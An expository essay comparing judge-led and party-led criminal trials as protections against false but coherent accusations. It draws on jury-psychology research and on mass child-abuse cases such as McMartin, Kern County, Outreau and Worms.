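# Judge-led and party-led trials as protections against false stories

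## What are the two kinds of trial, and what is a narrative error?

Criminal courts in most countries use one of two broad procedures, or a mixture of them. In adversarial procedure, which developed in England and spread to the United States and other common-law countries, opposing parties gather and present the evidence, and a largely passive judge or jury decides. In inquisitorial procedure, the tradition of continental Europe, an official with a duty to seek the truth gathers evidence for and against the suspect, and the trial judge leads the questioning. *International Perspectives on Wrongful Convictions* (Jolicoeur, 2010), a report on a workshop at the US National Institute of Justice, describes the adversarial prosecutor as the direct opponent of the defence, and the inquisitorial prosecutor as someone who also seeks the truth.

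Both judge-led and party-led courts sometimes convict people on the basis of a coherent but false account. In France's Outreau affair, for example, a court convicted innocent people of child abuse in 2004 on such an account. An investigating judge may be better or worse at catching these accounts than two opposing parties, depending a good deal on who does what and when.

### A serious case in England

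Suppose a woman reports a rape. In England, the police interview her, collect forensic evidence and question the suspect, who may have a lawyer with him. The Crown Prosecution Service, which is separate from the police, decides whether to charge him. The prosecution and the defence then each prepare their own case. The prosecution chooses its witnesses, and it must disclose to the defence any material that weakens the prosecution case or helps the defence. The defence can look for witnesses and hire experts, as far as its money allows. A judge rules on what evidence the jury may hear but does not direct the search for it.

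The twelve jurors at the trial have read nothing about the evidence. The prosecution calls its witnesses and questions them, and the defence cross-examines them, then calls its own. The judge may ask a clarifying question, and sums up the law and the evidence at the end. The jury decides in private and gives no reasons. American trials are similar. Cavallini and Cirillo note in *Reducing Disparities in Civil Procedure Systems* that American jurors, unlike European judges, get no written summary of the issues and evidence in advance. The jurors also cannot let the lawyers know that a point has already convinced them, so the lawyers cover everything and often call extra witnesses to be safe.

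A convicted defendant in England needs permission to appeal. The Court of Appeal asks whether the conviction is safe, and it usually looks for a legal mistake or fresh evidence. It does not normally hear all the witnesses again. If the jury believed a false story but there was no legal mistake, the appeal judges have little basis for finding the conviction unsafe.

### The same case in France

The French police also begin the inquiry, under the direction of a public prosecutor. Rape is a *crime*, the gravest of the three French classes of offence, and the prosecutor must hand every *crime* to an investigating judge (*juge d'instruction*). This step is optional for *délits*, the middle class of offence, according to the Justice Ministry's official statistical yearbook, *Références statistiques Justice* (2026). A victim can also trigger a judge's investigation by filing a complaint as a civil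 party, and 28% of those opened in 2025 began that way.

The investigating judge can summon witnesses, order searches and expert reports, authorise telephone taps, and bring an accuser face to face with a suspect. The police do much of the legwork on the judge's instructions. Every statement and report enters the case file, or dossier, the written record on which later judges rely. The judge may place a person under formal investigation on "indices graves ou concordants" (serious or concordant signs) that make guilt likely. Because the wording is "or" rather than "and", signs that agree with one another can be enough to make someone a formal suspect even if none is weighty alone.

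A formal suspect has the right to a lawyer and can ask the investigating judge to pursue particular lines of inquiry. If the judge refuses, the defence can go to the investigation chamber, the appeal court panel that reviews the investigating judge's decisions. A different judge decides on detention before trial. When the investigation ends, the investigating judge either dismisses the case or sends the suspect to trial. The Ministère de la Justice counts 30,762 suspects whose investigations ended in 2025. Judges dismissed the case against 27% of them and sent the other 73% to trial, but the figures cannot show whether the right people had their cases dismissed. The process is also slow, taking 36 months on average, and 40 months for suspects whose cases were dismissed. Nearly half of those sent to trial for a *crime* were in detention at the time.

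The investigating judge takes no part in the trial. An assize court, made up of three professional judges and six jurors, hears the most serious cases. Since 2023, a court of five professional judges has heard most crimes that carry up to twenty years in prison. The presiding judge has read the case file and uses it to question the defendant, the witnesses and the experts, whom the prosecutor and the lawyers can also question. Assize jurors have not read the file, so they hear the evidence aloud in the order the presiding judge sets.

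Review after conviction goes further than in England. A convicted defendant can have a second assize court rehear the whole case, including the witnesses, before the Court of Cassation considers points of law. However, the second court starts from the same case file, so any flaw in the original interviews carries over.

### Mixed systems

Few French cases take this full route. The Ministère de la Justice counts 664,768 suspects whom prosecutors pursued in 2025, of whom 34,989 (about 5.3%) went to an investigating judge. The figure is provisional and counts a person once for each case. The share is far smaller when measured against everything that reaches prosecutors. The ministry's *Fiche de synthèse annuelle 2025 sur les indicateurs statistiques pénaux* (2026) records 4,562,900 complaints and police reports for the year, against 16,350 judicial investigations opened, or roughly 0.4%. In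 the rest, the police investigate under a prosecutor. Investigating judges therefore handle the worst accusations, where a false story does the most harm.

Germany abolished the office of investigating judge in 1975. Prosecutors now direct investigations and must by law look for evidence that clears the suspect as well as evidence that incriminates them. Judges still authorise searches and detention, and at trial the presiding judge, who knows the case file, leads the questioning.

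Common-law countries borrow in the other direction. Participants in the workshop Jolicoeur reported pointed to reforms in England and Wales that require the police to test alternative hypotheses, and to Canada, where an adversarial trial can lead to an inquisitorial review of a suspected wrongful conviction. They also observed that many American defendants plead guilty, so no contest over the evidence takes place. It therefore makes more sense to compare particular features than to compare "France" with "England". Such features include who looks for the evidence and what the deciders have read before they hear a witness.

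### How deciders turn evidence into a story

Evidence reaches a court in pieces, out of order and with gaps. The American psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie studied how jurors use it and proposed the story model. A juror first builds a story, a sequence of actions in time linked by people's motives and goals. Some of it comes from the testimony, and the juror infers the rest from knowledge of similar events and of how stories usually go. Next the juror learns the possible verdicts from the judge's instructions on the law, then looks for the one that best fits the story. If the story does not satisfy every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, the juror should acquit. Pennington and Hastie's distinctive claim is that jurors base the decision on the story, and no longer on the raw evidence they used to build it.

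Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, define the qualities that make a juror accept a story and feel sure of it. *Coverage* is how much of the evidence the story accounts for. *Coherence* combines consistency (the story contains no contradictions), plausibility (it matches what the juror knows of the world) and completeness (no motive or action is missing). *Uniqueness* means that only one coherent story is available, and a second coherent story lowers belief in the first.

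A story can score well on all of these even if its sources are poor. In *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, Hastie and Pennington conclude that consistency and plausibility sway jurors, who give too little weight to the credibility of the sources and the strength of the inferences from evidence to conclusion.

An experiment shows how much the order of evidence can matter. In earlier interviews, jurors who reached different verdicts had told different stories, but they might have chosen a verdict first and made up a story to justify it. To test whether the story influences the verdict, Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, played 130 students a taped summary of a real murder trial, with fifty statements for the prosecution and fifty for the defence. They varied only the order, so that each side's statements followed either the sequence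 of the events or the sequence in which witnesses had originally testified.

| Prosecution evidence | Defence evidence | Students choosing "guilty" |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Order of witnesses | 78% |
| Order of witnesses | Order of witnesses | 63% |
| Order of events | Order of events | 59% |
| Order of witnesses | Order of events | 31% |

The order of the evidence alone moved the conviction rate by 47 percentage points. This is good evidence that ease of storytelling affects verdicts, at least among students who hear a short tape and do not deliberate. It does not show which verdict was correct. Hastie and Pennington also acknowledge that they had not studied cases that arouse prejudice or strong emotion, as accusations of child abuse do.

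The story people accept also affects what they remember. In another study that Pennington and Hastie describe, people were more likely to "recognise" statements that belonged to the story behind their verdict, including statements they had never heard. This resembles the memory part of confirmation bias, which is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour a belief already held. For an investigator, bias in seeking evidence matters most, because evidence that nobody looks for never enters the file.

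Hastie and Pennington expect judges to build stories as jurors do, but they had watched only four judges respond to two trials. Those four spent much more time than jurors on credibility and on the links in the reasoning. They also tended to decide a case by its similarity to one they remembered, such as a typical barroom brawl. Four judges are too few to prove much either way, and researchers have since run experiments on judges' own bias.

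### Anchored narratives

Three psychologists in the Netherlands, Willem Wagenaar, Peter van Koppen and Hans Crombag, took the story model and asked when a court *ought* to believe a story. They had examined Dutch criminal cases and found many in which a good story with thin evidence beat a worse story with better evidence. They had also learned the danger of storytelling in court from experiments like those of Pennington and Hastie, as Bex and Verheij (2020) recount in *Stories about Evidence*. Their theory of anchored narratives, published in the early 1990s, requires a story to be both well made and tied to reality.

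The tie works through generalisations. For example, a witness's statement that she saw the defendant at the scene supports the story only if something like "people who see a familiar face in good light usually identify it correctly" is true and applies to her. If the street was dark, the court can no longer rely on that generalisation and needs further evidence, which rests on a generalisation of its own. This continues until the court reaches a generalisation that nobody has good reason to doubt. One of the theory's ten rules requires the anchors for different parts of the charge to be independent of each other, and another forbids a conviction when a competing story has equally good or better anchors.

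A court can be wrong about which assumptions are "safe". If it sincerely believes that confident witnesses are accurate, it will anchor a case to that belief and feel secure. Under the theory, the court must state its assumption, which at least gives someone else the chance to challenge it.

### A coherent story that is false

In an invented example, a bakery burns down at night. A week earlier, the owner had dismissed an employee, Paul, after a shouting match. Paul bought a can of petrol on the afternoon of the fire. He tells the police he spent the evening at home, but his telephone records prove he did not. A neighbour saw a man in a dark jacket near the bakery, and when an officer asks whether it could have been Paul, she says yes. A second neighbour, who has talked with the first, says he saw Paul too.

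The story has a motive, a means, an opportunity and a lie to cover it up, and it accounts for all the evidence. But a fault in the oven's wiring started the fire. Paul bought the petrol for a lawnmower, and he lied because he was working that night for cash he had not declared. Nobody had established that the fire was arson, which was only an assumption in the story.

The two neighbours do the most damage. Suppose a witness is four times as likely to name Paul if he was there as if he was not. Two witnesses who reached that answer separately would multiply the odds that Paul was there by sixteen (four times four). If the second merely repeats the first, the factor stays at four. If the officer's question also produced the first answer, the factor may be close to one, and the two statements together prove almost nothing, although on paper they still look like two witnesses who agree. Agreement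 therefore proves little unless the sources are independent, meaning that neither another witness nor the questioner shaped either statement.

A court that convicts Paul commits a narrative error. It accepts a false account because its parts fit together, even though the evidence does not independently support it.

### The two tasks of a safeguard

Someone has to produce a rival story, in this case that the oven caught fire and that Paul was hiding undeclared work. The rival story has to be reasonably strong. Hastie (2008), in *What's the story?*, cites experiments by McKenzie, Lee and Chen in which a weak defence story led to more guilty verdicts than no defence story. Someone also has to test whether the evidence independently supports the first story, for example by asking a fire expert who has never heard of Paul where the fire began, and by finding out what the first neighbour said before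 the officer mentioned Paul's name. Mackor and van Koppen, in *The Scenario Theory about Evidence in Criminal Law*, include both requirements in a later Dutch theory, under which a court judges the indictment's scenario against alternative scenarios and against the evidence.

Adversarial procedure leaves both tasks mainly to the defence. Participants in a workshop that Jolicoeur reported on attributed that system's problems largely to underfunded defence lawyers. Inquisitorial procedure gives both tasks first to the investigating judge, who may have to perform them on a story he or she helped build.

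## Does investigating a case, or reading its file, commit a judge to one story?

In the invented bakery case, suppose the investigating judge suspects Paul from the second day. The judge orders Paul's telephone records, a search of his flat and another interview with the neighbour, all reasonable steps. Nobody asks an electrician to examine the oven. Six months later, the file holds forty documents about Paul and none about the wiring. A trial judge can read every page fairly and still find only one story. In this way, a false account can reach trial looking well supported.

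Bias can affect which witnesses an investigator sees, which tests they order and how they word their questions. It can also affect how much weight a reader gives to material already in the file. A fair-minded newcomer can correct a biased reading by rereading the file, but has much less chance of correcting bias in how the evidence was gathered, because the file doesn't show which reports were never commissioned.

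Each kind of bias can also strengthen the other. Interrogators who presume guilt tend to ask questions that make a suspect nervous and defensive. Innocent people react the same way, but the interrogators may take the nervousness as a sign of guilt and record that impression in the file as evidence.

Pennington and Hastie's jurors built a story out of the evidence. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe how the story can also change the way people weigh the evidence. As a person settles on the most coherent account, they give more weight to information that supports it and less to information against it. Psychologists call this a coherence shift. The first neighbour's hesitant "yes" seems firmer once the reader knows about the petrol, even though the petrol has no bearing on how well she could see.

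### Choosing the next inquiry

In *Context effect and confirmation bias in criminal fact finding*, Rassin (2020) studied how 105 Dutch criminal judges gather evidence. Each read a ten-page file on a street assault. The victim and his girlfriend had recognised the suspect from photographs, two acquaintances had described him as aggressive that evening, and he had confessed. Another eyewitness had looked at the photographs and recognised nobody. The judges decided whether to convict, then chose as many further inquiries as they liked from a list of eighteen. Earlier research had classed nine as likely to incriminate the suspect and nine as likely to exonerate him.

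Rassin randomly assigned each judge one of two versions of the file. In the unfriendly version, the suspect had a diagnosis of psychopathy, four earlier offences instead of one and an untrustworthy-looking face. The victim's injuries were permanent, and the exonerating evidence came later in the file. None of these differences is legally evidence of guilt, yet 62% of the judges who read this version convicted, against 32% of those who read the other, friendly version. They also chose more incriminating inquiries, 2.67 on average against 1.98. The difference in exonerating inquiries (1.13 against 1.44) could be due to chance.

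A sharper difference appeared when Rassin sorted the judges by their verdict.

| Judge's verdict | Average number of incriminating inquiries | Average number of exonerating inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Convict (50 judges) | 2.34 | 0.76 |
| Acquit (55 judges) | 2.35 | 1.75 |

The judges who convicted wanted as much incriminating material as those who did not, but they asked for fewer than half as many inquiries that might have cleared the suspect. Omissions of this kind would leave the oven unexamined.

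This comparison is weaker than the one between the two files, because Rassin could not assign verdicts at random. Cautious judges may both acquit more and check more. The label "incriminating" also exaggerates the bias somewhat, because it covers a DNA test on the clothes of the victim and his girlfriend, which could clear the suspect as well as incriminate him. Of the judges with the unfriendly file, 95% wanted this test, compared with 66% of the others. The answers about the confession are more worrying. Although the confession was the same in both files, 56% of the judges with the friendly file wanted to know whether the police had questioned the suspect properly, but only 33% of those with the unfriendly file did. As Rassin acknowledges, the judges never learned what their chosen inquiries would have found, so the experiment cannot show that a one-sided choice leads to a wrong verdict.

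Dutch judges can order further investigation in real cases, so the study applies to inquisitorial procedure more directly than most. Rassin and two colleagues had already found confirmation bias in undergraduates who read a simpler version of the same file, so anyone with a suspect in mind seems prone to it, including the English detectives who direct inquiries instead of the trial judge. The two procedures differ in who else can order a missing test. An English defence lawyer can commission one if there is money for it, but a French defence lawyer has to ask the investigating judge, whose theory the test might overturn.

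### Reading the file before the trial

In Germany, the court that will try a case first reads the file and decides whether a conviction is likely enough to justify a trial. Bernd Schünemann, a German professor of criminal law, argued that this commits the judges before they have heard a witness. He relied on the theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people dislike holding conflicting beliefs and look for the easiest way to remove the conflict. A judge who thinks the defendant is probably guilty may expect a witness to confirm it. If the witness clears the defendant instead, the judge can decide that the witness is not credible, that other witnesses are enough for a conviction anyway, or that the defendant is probably innocent. The last option means giving up a belief that much of the file supports, so Schünemann expected judges to choose it only when the exonerating evidence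 was exceptionally strong.

He and his colleague Wolfgang Bandilla tested this at the University of Mannheim in the 1980s. Barton's lecture to defence lawyers, *Der Zeitpunkt des Beweisantrages unter Berücksichtigung des Inertia-Effektes* (1993), describes three of the experiments. In the first, 45 participants acting as judges read either an incriminating investigation file or an ambivalent one, and said whether they would open a trial. They all then read the same trial record, which contained evidence for and against guilt. Those who had read the incriminating file convicted more often and felt surer of their decision.

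In the second experiment, 34 trainee lawyers all read both the investigation file and a trial record. For one group, the record ended with a surprise defence witness who accused the prosecution witnesses of lying and plotting against the defendant. This group convicted more often than the other (80% against 68%). The gap amounts to about two verdicts, so it is weak evidence that a late defence witness backfires. However, this group also rated the main prosecution witnesses as significantly more credible than the other group did, which fits Schünemann's prediction.

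In the third experiment, 35 judges and prosecutors worked through a long computer simulation of a trial. One group had received the whole investigation file a few days earlier and the other had not. Everyone who had read the file convicted, a significantly higher rate than in the other group. The file readers also remembered less of what a late defence witness had said and attributed statements to him that he had never made.

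A higher conviction rate after reading the file is not in itself a mistake, because the file readers had more information and an incriminating file gives some reason to suspect guilt. The experiments also had no correct answer to check the verdicts against. The memory errors are better evidence of bias, because extra information doesn't justify recalling testimony that a witness never gave.

Barton also limits the effect to cases with ambivalent evidence, and an earlier Mannheim experiment failed because its evidence was not ambivalent. Bandilla's witnesses were prison inmates, whose word a judge could easily discount. Where there is reliable forensic evidence, Barton expects little or no effect. The effect could still arise in many sexual abuse cases, since they often come down to one person's word against another's. He adds that usually only a minority of the judges on a German panel have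 read the file. The lay judges have not, but they may reason that if a colleague found enough suspicion to open the trial, the defendant is probably guilty.

The order of a trial may partly offset the effect. Engel, Glöckner and Timme, in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, explain that psychology allows two opposite predictions. An early interpretation may influence how people understand everything that follows, or the last evidence may determine how they see the whole case. German defendants speak last, which should help them if the second prediction is right. Barton doubts that this makes up for the prosecution's head start.

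A later study with a larger sample found less bias among professionals. In it, 143 German judges and prosecutors read about a suspect and then read a witness report that either fitted or contradicted the suspicion. The witnessing conditions were identical, but participants judged them slightly poorer when the report contradicted the suspicion. Their ratings of the witness's trustworthiness and the statement's reliability did not differ significantly between the two versions. Reading a short vignette commits nobody to very much, though, and a real court has more at stake. In 2005 a German court imprisoned a farmer's wife and a daughter's former boyfriend for killing the farmer, dismembering him and feeding him to the farm animals. In 2009 his body was found with his car in the Danube. The courts at first refused a retrial, reasoning that a different manner of death did not alter the other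 findings.

The Mannheim results count against letting judges read the file in advance, but not against inquisitorial procedure as a whole. In *Perseverance in Courtroom Decisions*, Schünemann and Bandilla (1989) reviewed German and American simulations, including some in which cross-examination exposed an incriminating statement as false or useless. They concluded that the best arrangement is probably a judge who runs the trial actively but knows nothing about the case beforehand. Neither the German nor the American system has such a judge. One plausible reason to prefer one is that the judge could follow up doubts as they arise, without having already settled on an account from the file. But lawyers would then have to bring out facts that the file now supplies, and an unprepared judge might miss a contradiction with an earlier statement. That would be a serious drawback in abuse cases,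 where the way an accusation changed between interviews may be the best clue that it is false.

### Deciding on detention before deciding on guilt

Detaining a suspect before trial may commit a judge to the suspicion more than reading about it does, because the judge has acted on it. For *‘Guilty, no doubt’*, Moa Lidén of Uppsala University, with Gräns and Juslin, gave 64 Swedish judges eight scenarios. The judges decided whether to detain the suspect in some scenarios and learned what a colleague had decided in others. They then rated the defendant's trustworthiness and the strength of the evidence, and decided on guilt.

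The judges trusted detained defendants less than others, whoever had ordered the detention. When they, rather than a colleague, had ordered it, they also rated the incriminating evidence and the evidence as a whole as stronger, and were more likely to convict. But the judges who chose detention may have leaned towards guilt from the start, since a judge who finds the evidence strong is more likely both to detain and to convict. Judges whose colleague had made the decision were not selected in this way, so some of the difference may come from first impressions rather than from the act of ordering detention.

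The study concerns a combination of roles that either judge-led or party-led procedure can allow or forbid. Swedish judges do not investigate, and the parties present most of the evidence at trial. France already gives the detention decision to a judge who does not conduct the investigation. The problem hardly arises in an English jury trial, because the jurors have made no earlier decision in the case.

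Prosecutors can become committed too. *From devil's advocate to crime fighter* (Lidén, Gräns and Juslin, 2019) found that Swedish prosecutors were reasonably balanced while deciding whether to charge a suspect, and could argue against their own case. After pressing charges, they leaned towards guilt. Sixty law and psychology students leaned further towards guilt when the suspect was under arrest, and they did so before, during and after the decision to charge. Training or experience may have protected the prosecutors until they took a public position.

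This complicates the simple case against the investigating judge. Adversarial procedure also starts with police officers and prosecutors who form a theory early, and its juries see only what they and the defence have found. But it does not require the police, the prosecutor and the court to share one file, and it gives someone a professional reason to attack the theory. An investigating judge, who has a duty to look for exonerating evidence, is in a similar position to the Swedish prosecutors before they charged anyone. The duty may work reasonably well until the judge places someone under formal investigation or asks for their detention. After that, dropping the case means admitting that an innocent person has suffered because of it.

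### Remedies

Lidén, Gräns and Juslin concluded that changing the decision-maker has the best support among the remedies they tried, ahead of a more structured way of weighing evidence. In a further experiment on the structured approach, 80 law students either rated each piece of evidence separately before judging the total, or judged only the total. Those who rated each piece thought the total evidence weaker, but they were no less likely to find the defendant guilty.

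Having to state the opposite case helped only a little. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) tested this with 239 professional judges and 372 lay judges in Sweden, who assessed how far an eyewitness's previous conviction affected his credibility. Giving reasons for and against slightly reduced the professional judges' bias and had no measurable effect on the lay judges. Neither group had shown much bias to begin with, so there was little to reduce. Assessing a witness with a previous conviction is also a milder test of the technique than doubting a theory after working on it for a year.

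Barton advises defence lawyers to present their account as early as possible, before the judges have formed their own, unless the lawyers have evidence so solid that no judge could explain it away. In the bakery case, Paul's lawyer could ask the investigating judge to bring in the electrician in the first month, since the oven may have been scrapped by the time of the trial.

A second judge does less to correct bias in how evidence is gathered. The Swedish judges who took over from a colleague rated the evidence in the scenario and could not have more gathered. A French detention judge or investigation chamber did not build the theory of the case, but starts from the investigating judge's file. If that file doesn't record that Paul's neighbours talked to each other, even an unbiased reader will count them as two independent witnesses. To learn that they had talked, the reader would have to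 question them again or order someone else to do it.

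## Have party contests done better than judge-led inquiries with mass accusations of child abuse?

France's Outreau affair was one of a series of mass accusations of child abuse that began in California in the early 1980s and spread to several other countries. In these cases, children, sometimes joined by adults, describe abuse by a group, the list of suspects grows as the questioning continues, and little physical evidence turns up against most of them. The courts used different procedures, which allows a rough comparison. In Outreau, an investigating judge's inquiry led to the trial of 17 people. The first court convicted ten of them in 2004, including four who had abused children, and a second court cleared the other six in 2005.

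### McMartin

In 1983, a mother told the police in Manhattan Beach, near Los Angeles, that Ray Buckey, a teacher at the McMartin preschool, had abused her young son. The police arrested Buckey but lacked the evidence to prosecute him. They then wrote to about 200 parents, naming him, listing the sexual acts they suspected and asking the parents to question their children. The accusation could then spread among families before any trained interviewer had spoken to the children.

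Children's Institute International, a therapy clinic in Los Angeles, then interviewed several hundred of the children. Its staff asked highly suggestive questions, and by spring 1984 the number of supposed victims had reached 360. Some children described flying witches and tunnels under the school, but excavations found no tunnels. Prosecutors charged seven people, including Buckey, his mother, his sister and his grandmother.

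The defence could first challenge the statements at a preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether a case is strong enough for trial. The hearing took 20 months. In 1986, a new district attorney called the evidence "incredibly weak" and dropped the charges against five of the seven defendants, but he took Buckey and his mother to trial.

The clinic had videotaped its interviews, so the jury did not have to rely on anyone's memory of them. The adults on the tapes spoke far more than the children, who at first resisted the suggestion that anyone had abused them. Michael Maloney, a clinical psychologist who had reviewed the tapes, testified that the examiner had generated many of the children's statements. In January 1990, the jury acquitted Buckey's mother on all counts and Buckey on 52 of 65, but could not agree on the other 13. Prosecutors retried some of those counts and gave up when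 a second jury could not agree either. Buckey had spent almost five years in jail without a conviction.

The contest prevented a wrongful conviction, but most of the jurors had not concluded that the story was false. Nine of the eleven who spoke to the press afterwards said they believed someone had molested the children. They acquitted because the evidence left them unsure who had done it.

The parties' control of the evidence also caused problems. For three years, prosecutors withheld evidence that the mother who made the first complaint was mentally ill. One prosecutor left the case in protest and said his colleagues had also hidden the fact that her son had not picked Buckey out from photographs. Under French procedure, both facts should have gone into the case file, which the defence can read. To save time, the trial judge allowed the defence one medical expert against the prosecution's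 seven, and the prosecution then reminded the jury of the difference.

### Kern County

Courts in Kern County, just north of Los Angeles County, worked under the same state law in the same decade and did convict defendants. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, an American database of overturned convictions, they sent at least 30 people to prison between 1984 and 1986 in a group of connected child-abuse cases. Eight more people accepted plea bargains that kept them out of prison. Twenty of the prisoners were later exonerated, the last in 2008. Crime Library's *The McMartin Daycare Case* instead gives 46 arrests, 30 convictions and 22 reversals, but some of those reversals were on technicalities and do not establish innocence.

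The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Pitts* (1990) describes how one of these accusations grew. Three brothers, aged six to ten, lived with their father and visited their mother, Marcella Pitts, and her partner Ricky. In February 1984, a deputy asked them about Ricky. The youngest described one incident and the middle brother another, and both said that nothing else had happened. The eldest denied any abuse. A week later, a sergeant told the youngest he had heard that things had been happening to him, and the boy then accused his mother. By 7 March, all three brothers were accusing Ricky, and the accusations were now of repeated abuse. By early June, two of them were describing group abuse by many adults, with someone taking pictures. Later that month, the accounts also included chains and straps.

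A girl in the same family at first angrily denied that anything had happened. Carol Darling coordinated the district attorney's sex-abuse programme, and her husband supervised the sheriff's unit for sex crimes against children. Darling recalled meeting the girl 20 to 25 times, though they discussed sexual matters at only four of the meetings. In late November, two weeks before the trial began, the girl said she had been molested.

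Abused children often reveal what happened gradually, so a growing account does not prove that the account is false. But this case had other reasons for doubt. Searches of several homes found no films or photographs of the abuse. At line-ups, one child picked out people the police had apparently included only as fillers. The eldest brother pointed to a woman waiting outside a courtroom to testify in another trial. The police arrested her but never charged her.

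Lawyers for the seven defendants fought the case through months of evidence and repeatedly moved for a mistrial. In August 1985, the jury convicted all seven on every count, and the judge sentenced them to between 285 and 405 years each. An appeal court later overturned the convictions because prosecutors had committed misconduct in what it called their "blind quest to convict". It did not rule on whether the defendants were guilty (Los Angeles Times, 1990). All six child witnesses eventually withdrew their accusations (Los Angeles Times, *Counties Not Liable for DA's Errors, Court Says*, 1998). Ricky Pitts left prison after six and a half years.

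A second Kern County case shows more clearly how a contest can leave evidence out. In June 1984, John Stoll's former wife told the sheriff's department that she thought Stoll's lodger had molested the couple's six-year-old son. Investigators questioned the son and five of his friends. Most of the friends denied any abuse until the investigators had questioned them repeatedly and promised that they could go home if they admitted it. One boy said later that he had feared the authorities would deport his mother. The defence asked for medical examinations of the children, but the judge refused, to protect their privacy. He also excluded testimony from a psychologist who had examined two of Stoll's three co-defendants. The jury convicted all four defendants.

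In 1989, the California Supreme Court overturned the convictions of the two people the psychologist had examined, because the jury should have heard his testimony. The mistake did not affect Stoll's case, so he stayed in prison, although he had been convicted on evidence from the same children. At least two of the boys had withdrawn their accusations soon after the trial. The Northern California Innocence Project eventually traced the witnesses. Four said the abuse had never happened, one could not remember any abuse, and Stoll's son stood by his account. A judge threw out the conviction in 2004, after Stoll had served 20 years. State officials later found that he had committed none of the crimes.

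Outsiders had noticed the problem much earlier. In September 1985, the state attorney general announced an investigation into reports that as many as 29 Kern County children had died in satanic rituals. Two county grand juries, panels of citizens that in California also monitor local government, had asked for it because the children's reports contradicted each other, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985). The attorney general found that county investigators had coerced young witnesses into lying (Deseret News, 2009). But this was a review of investigators' methods, not an appeal. Both the Pitts and Stoll juries had convicted by the end of that September, and none of those defendants won an appeal for another four years.

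In an Associated Press interview carried by Deseret News, the district attorney, Edward Jagels, said he feared courts had overturned "perfectly legitimate convictions". He may be right about some of them, since a reversal for misconduct does not settle whether the defendant was guilty. Stoll's lodger had earlier convictions for child molestation and pleaded guilty to abusing three other boys in 2013. His record does not make the story that investigators drew from the children in 1984 more reliable.

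The McMartin and Kern County results probably differed partly because the McMartin jury could watch the interviews. In Kern County's Pitts case, the account of Darling's many meetings with the girl depended on Darling's memory. The McMartin defence also had several more years to prepare, and by 1990 the public had seen similar cases collapse.

### Wenatchee, Orkney and Martensville

In Wenatchee, a small city in Washington State, many suspects in a wave of prosecutions in 1994 and 1995 pleaded guilty, so their cases were never contested at trial. Many of them were poor or intellectually disabled. Those who hired private lawyers won acquittals. The main detective was the foster father of one of the principal accusers. All the prisoners eventually went free.

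In 1991, social workers in Orkney, Scotland, took nine children from four families after children from another family had described ritual abuse. A sheriff, a judge in Scotland, sent the nine children home after about five weeks without a hearing on the evidence, and no criminal trial followed. In Martensville, Saskatchewan, Canada, accusations against a home day-care service in 1992 grew to include several police officers, but most of the charges failed.

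### Worms

The German accusations, like those against Stoll and the Pittses, began in a family breakdown. During a divorce, someone alleged that two children from the Worms area had suffered sexual abuse. Fegert, Gerke and colleagues describe what followed in *Die Methode der forensischen Glaubhaftigkeitsbegutachtung im deutschen Sprachraum*. The youth welfare office referred the children's grandmother to Wildwasser, a child-protection association. A worker there told the children fairy tales designed to draw out disclosures and asked them leading questions. She became convinced that she had uncovered mass abuse. The association sent the children to a paediatrician, who confirmed her findings without considering natural causes for their injuries. The police arrested 25 people on suspicion of abusing 16 children.

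Prosecutors directed the inquiry, and the regional court in Mainz heard the charges in three trials. The second opened in April 1995 with 13 defendants and 89 counts, according to taz, a German newspaper. Police searches had found nothing to support the charges, so the cases rested on the children's statements and the paediatrician's report. Psychologists, including Max Steller, assessed the statements and concluded that suggestion had produced them. The court acquitted all 25 defendants in 1996 and 1997. The judge who presided over the second and third trials said the mass abuse in Worms had never happened.

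On Schünemann's theory, these judges should have been inclined to convict, because German judges read the case file before the trial. They acquitted anyway and, unlike the McMartin jurors, rejected the story itself. The psychologists were probably why, because they examined how the statements had come about, which was the weakest part of the case.

The acquittals came too late for many of the people involved. Some defendants had spent up to 21 months in detention, and one woman died in jail. Six of the children never returned to their parents. Five days after one girl entered a children's home, two doctors found strong signs that someone had sexually abused her. According to the judgment in the second trial, the abuse happened after the authorities, acting on the false story, had removed her from her family. Someone may therefore have abused her while she was in their care.

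### The German test for a statement

Two years after the last Worms acquittal, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH) set minimum standards for psychologists who assess whether a witness's statement is true. The judgment, BGH (1999), concerned a man whom a court in Ansbach had sentenced to six and a half years for abusing his adopted daughter. The court's own psychologist had found the 14-year-old's account credible. The defence submitted a detailed critique by a different psychologist and asked for a second report, but the court refused the request, saying that its expert was careful and experienced. The BGH took advice from the psychologists Steller and Klaus Fiedler and overturned the conviction. A party's challenge to an expert chosen by a judge therefore produced one of the main safeguards in German procedure.

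Under the standard, the expert first assumes that the statement is untrue, which the BGH calls the null hypothesis. The expert then works out how an untrue statement could have arisen in that case. The witness might be lying, or might have absorbed the account from an adult who questioned her. In the Ansbach case, the first psychologist had not tested the possibility that real assaults took place and the girl filled gaps in her memory in a way that exaggerated them. The expert tests each realistic explanation and treats the statement as true only when the facts no longer fit the assumption that it is untrue.

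Some of the tests are meant to detect lies. Liars find it hard to invent a complicated event and keep the account consistent, so they tend to leave out incidental details and unexpected complications. They also seldom correct themselves or admit to gaps in their memory, because they want to seem credible. Each of these features alone distinguishes true statements from lies only a little better than chance. Several together are more accurate, but the BGH forbids experts to count them and apply a pass mark.

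These features cannot detect suggestion, because a child who has come to believe a false account is not inventing anything and has no need to seem credible. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of true statements and 20% of deliberate lies are rich in detail. Detail then multiplies the odds of truth over lying by four. If 80% of suggested statements are also rich in detail, it does not change the odds of truth over suggestion. A vivid and sincere child may therefore be no more reliable than a hesitant one.

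To test for suggestion, the expert has to reconstruct the statement's history, including whom the child first told, what that person asked and how the account changed afterwards. In the Pitts case, the expert would have had to explain why the eldest brother denied any abuse in February but described it in March. Under this standard, a neutral expert has to construct rival explanations, a task that adversarial procedure leaves mainly to the defence.

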